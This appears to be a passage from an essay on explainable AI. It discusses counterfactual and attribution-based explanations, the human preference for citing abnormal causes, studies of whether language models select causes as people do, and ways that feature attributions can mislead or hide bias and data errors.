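In a pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 63% of participants preferred counterfactuals with the smallest raw change to ones based on a single set of feature weights for everybody, and 69% preferred those that changed the fewest features to the weighted ones. The researchers thought these majorities were too small to justify judging explanations by such measures. They then built a model of individual users' preferences, which predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy.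 If preferences vary that much from person to person, a general rule in favour of unusual features may not suit many users.

*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested explanations of what would *not* have changed a decision. Participants compared "Even if you asked for $65k you would be successful" with a version that added "as you have a fair credit score", and found the longer version more useful 69% of the time. A fair credit score is hardly unusual, but mentioning it informs an applicant who doesn't know that the decision depends on it.

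*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reports that user tests of counterfactual explanations had produced mixed results. Other factors seemed to matter more, such as how well users knew the subject and whether the task was to predict or to diagnose. None of the studies described here varied only how unusual the cited feature was. A direct test would give people two features with the same effect on the decision, one common and one rare, and ask which makes the better explanation.

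### Whether language models pick the causes people pick

Language models now write many explanations, so it matters whether they select causes as people do. In 2023, Nie and colleagues tested a range of models on their 144 stories. When an event was abnormal, people were about 25 percentage points more likely to say that it caused the outcome. This effect was stronger in OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and absent in several smaller models. People were also more inclined to pick events that broke a rule than events that were merely unusual. GPT-4 shared this tendency, but ChatGPT was more inclined to pick the merely unusual events.

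Overall agreement between the models and people was low. Nie and colleagues sorted the answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". GPT-4 matched people most often, on 43.1% of the stories. Random guessing among the three options would match about a third.

*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* tried in 2025 to improve on this by giving models a theory to follow. The language model lists the events in a story, then judges whether each was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, whether it broke a norm, and whether someone intended it. Fixed rules turn these judgements into an answer. For example, if an outcome needed several causes together, the rules count an event as a cause if it broke a norm or someone intended it.

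On 1,093 stories, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 63.8% to 71.8%. Four people who each judged 100 of the stories averaged 65.75%. People can score lower than the model because the "correct" answer is whatever most people said in the original experiments, and individuals often disagree with the majority. GPT-4o also produced most of the stories by rewriting older ones, and each rewrite kept the answer people gave to the original.

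Most of the improvement came from the rules. GPT-4o scored 58.7% unaided and 58.5% when it listed the events and their features but drew its own conclusion. With the rules, it scored 68.1%. So the models could often recognise that something in a story was abnormal, but they did not use this as people do until they were given rules based on psychologists' findings. The results are better evidence for those findings about people than for the idea that language models share people's habits.

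*Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) also includes the theory in its prompts. One prompt has a small model consider whether a factor was "NORMAL/expected/permitted" or abnormal before answering. Another states that people don't call every necessary factor a cause. Even if such prompts bring a model's answers closer to people's, we still would not know which causes it would select without them.

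Other evidence also suggests that training on human writing does not give models human habits of causal reasoning. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students on problems where either of two causes could produce an effect. If the effect has occurred and we learn that one cause was present, the other becomes less likely. Most of the models adjusted for this much more than the students, who adjusted only slightly. The students also seemed to allow for unmentioned causes more than most of the models did. The experiment tested probability judgements, not the selection of causes, but it is a reason to test models directly before relying on them to choose causes for human readers.

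### When the unusual feature misleads

A rare value may have nothing to do with the result. Lucic and colleagues assumed that unusual values lead to large errors, and checked this on their own data. All five of the most important features were outside the reasonable range in 48% of the badly wrong forecasts, compared with 24% of the others. But only 4% of forecasts were badly wrong, so out of 1,000 forecasts, we should expect five unusual values in about 19 bad ones and about 230 acceptable ones. When all five values are unusual, the forecast is still acceptable about 92% of the time.

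Omar's bank has less of this problem, because a feature gets a share of his score only if the model gives it weight. But chance can also affect the shares. Merrick and Taly used a random sample of 100 reference cases to explain a forecast of bicycle rentals, and the hour of the day got a share of −10. The 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to 15, so it was unclear whether the hour raised or lowered the forecast. Merrick and Taly recommend reporting such intervals.

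A language model may add to the problem by supplying a cause for what is only noise. Simari and Martinez (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave models 1,000 medical scenarios in which the data did not support any causal link, and all of the models consistently inferred one. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) describes a way to audit explanations for causal claims that go beyond the evidence. Models explain the same unusual day in a person's sensor data several times, with more or less evidence and with or without an instruction to stay within it. If a model's explanations are equally confident each time, the model is probably not relying on the evidence.

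Belonging to a minority may also be what is unusual about someone. In Merrick and Taly's example, a removals firm's model recommends only men who are good at lifting, and 90% of the applicants are men. When the model recommends a man, his sex gets a share of 0.05 and his lifting gets 0.45, although the model requires both. Merrick and Taly regard this as a flaw. The same calculation for a woman who is good at lifting gives her sex a share of −0.7. The explanation of her rejection reveals the discrimination, but a firm that looked only at explanations for successful applicants could easily miss it.

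In other cases, citing the unusual feature may be accurate but unhelpful. Suppose a bank's model gives lower scores to people with no credit history, including many recent immigrants. If the bank explains these immigrants' scores by comparing them with all applicants, each will get much the same explanation. If it compares them with other recent immigrants instead, the missing history drops out of the explanation, and an applicant can see what else lowered her score. But if the bank used only the second comparison, nobody would see how much penalising a missing credit history lowers the scores of immigrants as a group.

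A fault that affects everyone is harder to spot, as smoking is in Rose's population where everyone smokes. Suppose a software error adds one missed payment to every record at Omar's bank. His record now shows four, and the average rises from 0.2 to 1.2. The error takes half a point off his score, but the share attributed to his missed payments is still −0.5 × (4 − 1.2) = −1.4. The other applicants' shares are also unchanged, so no applicant's explanation will reveal the error.

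The error does lower the *average* score by half a point, so the bank could report the average separately and compare it with last month's, or check whether the model's predictions for borrowers as a whole match how many of them repay. Neither check would catch a fault that had been there from the start and had also affected the repayment records. To find such a fault, someone would have to check the data against another source.

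An explanation can also satisfy people while misdescribing what the model did. One of Swamy and colleagues' prompts simply asked a language model to contrast what happened with what could have happened. Only 45% to 65% of the resulting reports kept to the attribution results, depending on the attribution method. When the prompt also told the language model to rephrase the question first, about 99% did.

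The prompt that asked for abnormal causes did just as well on this check, but an explanation can keep to the results and still be incomplete. A language model that selects abnormal, recent and controllable causes may leave out the feature that mattered most to the prediction because it was none of these. Readers could notice the omission if the full list of attributions appeared beside the written explanation.

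Using several baselines can reveal features that a single average hides. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that a well-educated person was unlikely to earn more than $50,000 a year. The person had no capital gains, like over 90% of people in the data, and this feature received an attribution of only −0.03 when the baseline was the whole dataset. Merrick and Taly then grouped the reference cases by the explanations they produced. Against one group, which made up 4.4% of the data and had an average predicted probability of 0.99, the lack of capital gains received −0.70. Having no capital gains was normal in the population, but it was the main difference between this person and the people with the highest predicted probability of earning over $50,000.

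Using several baselines also makes it harder for an organisation to choose only the one that suits its interests. If the removals firm compared women only with other women, their sex would get a share of zero in every explanation, even though the calculation was correct. A rejected applicant could object to the comparison only if the firm told her what it was.
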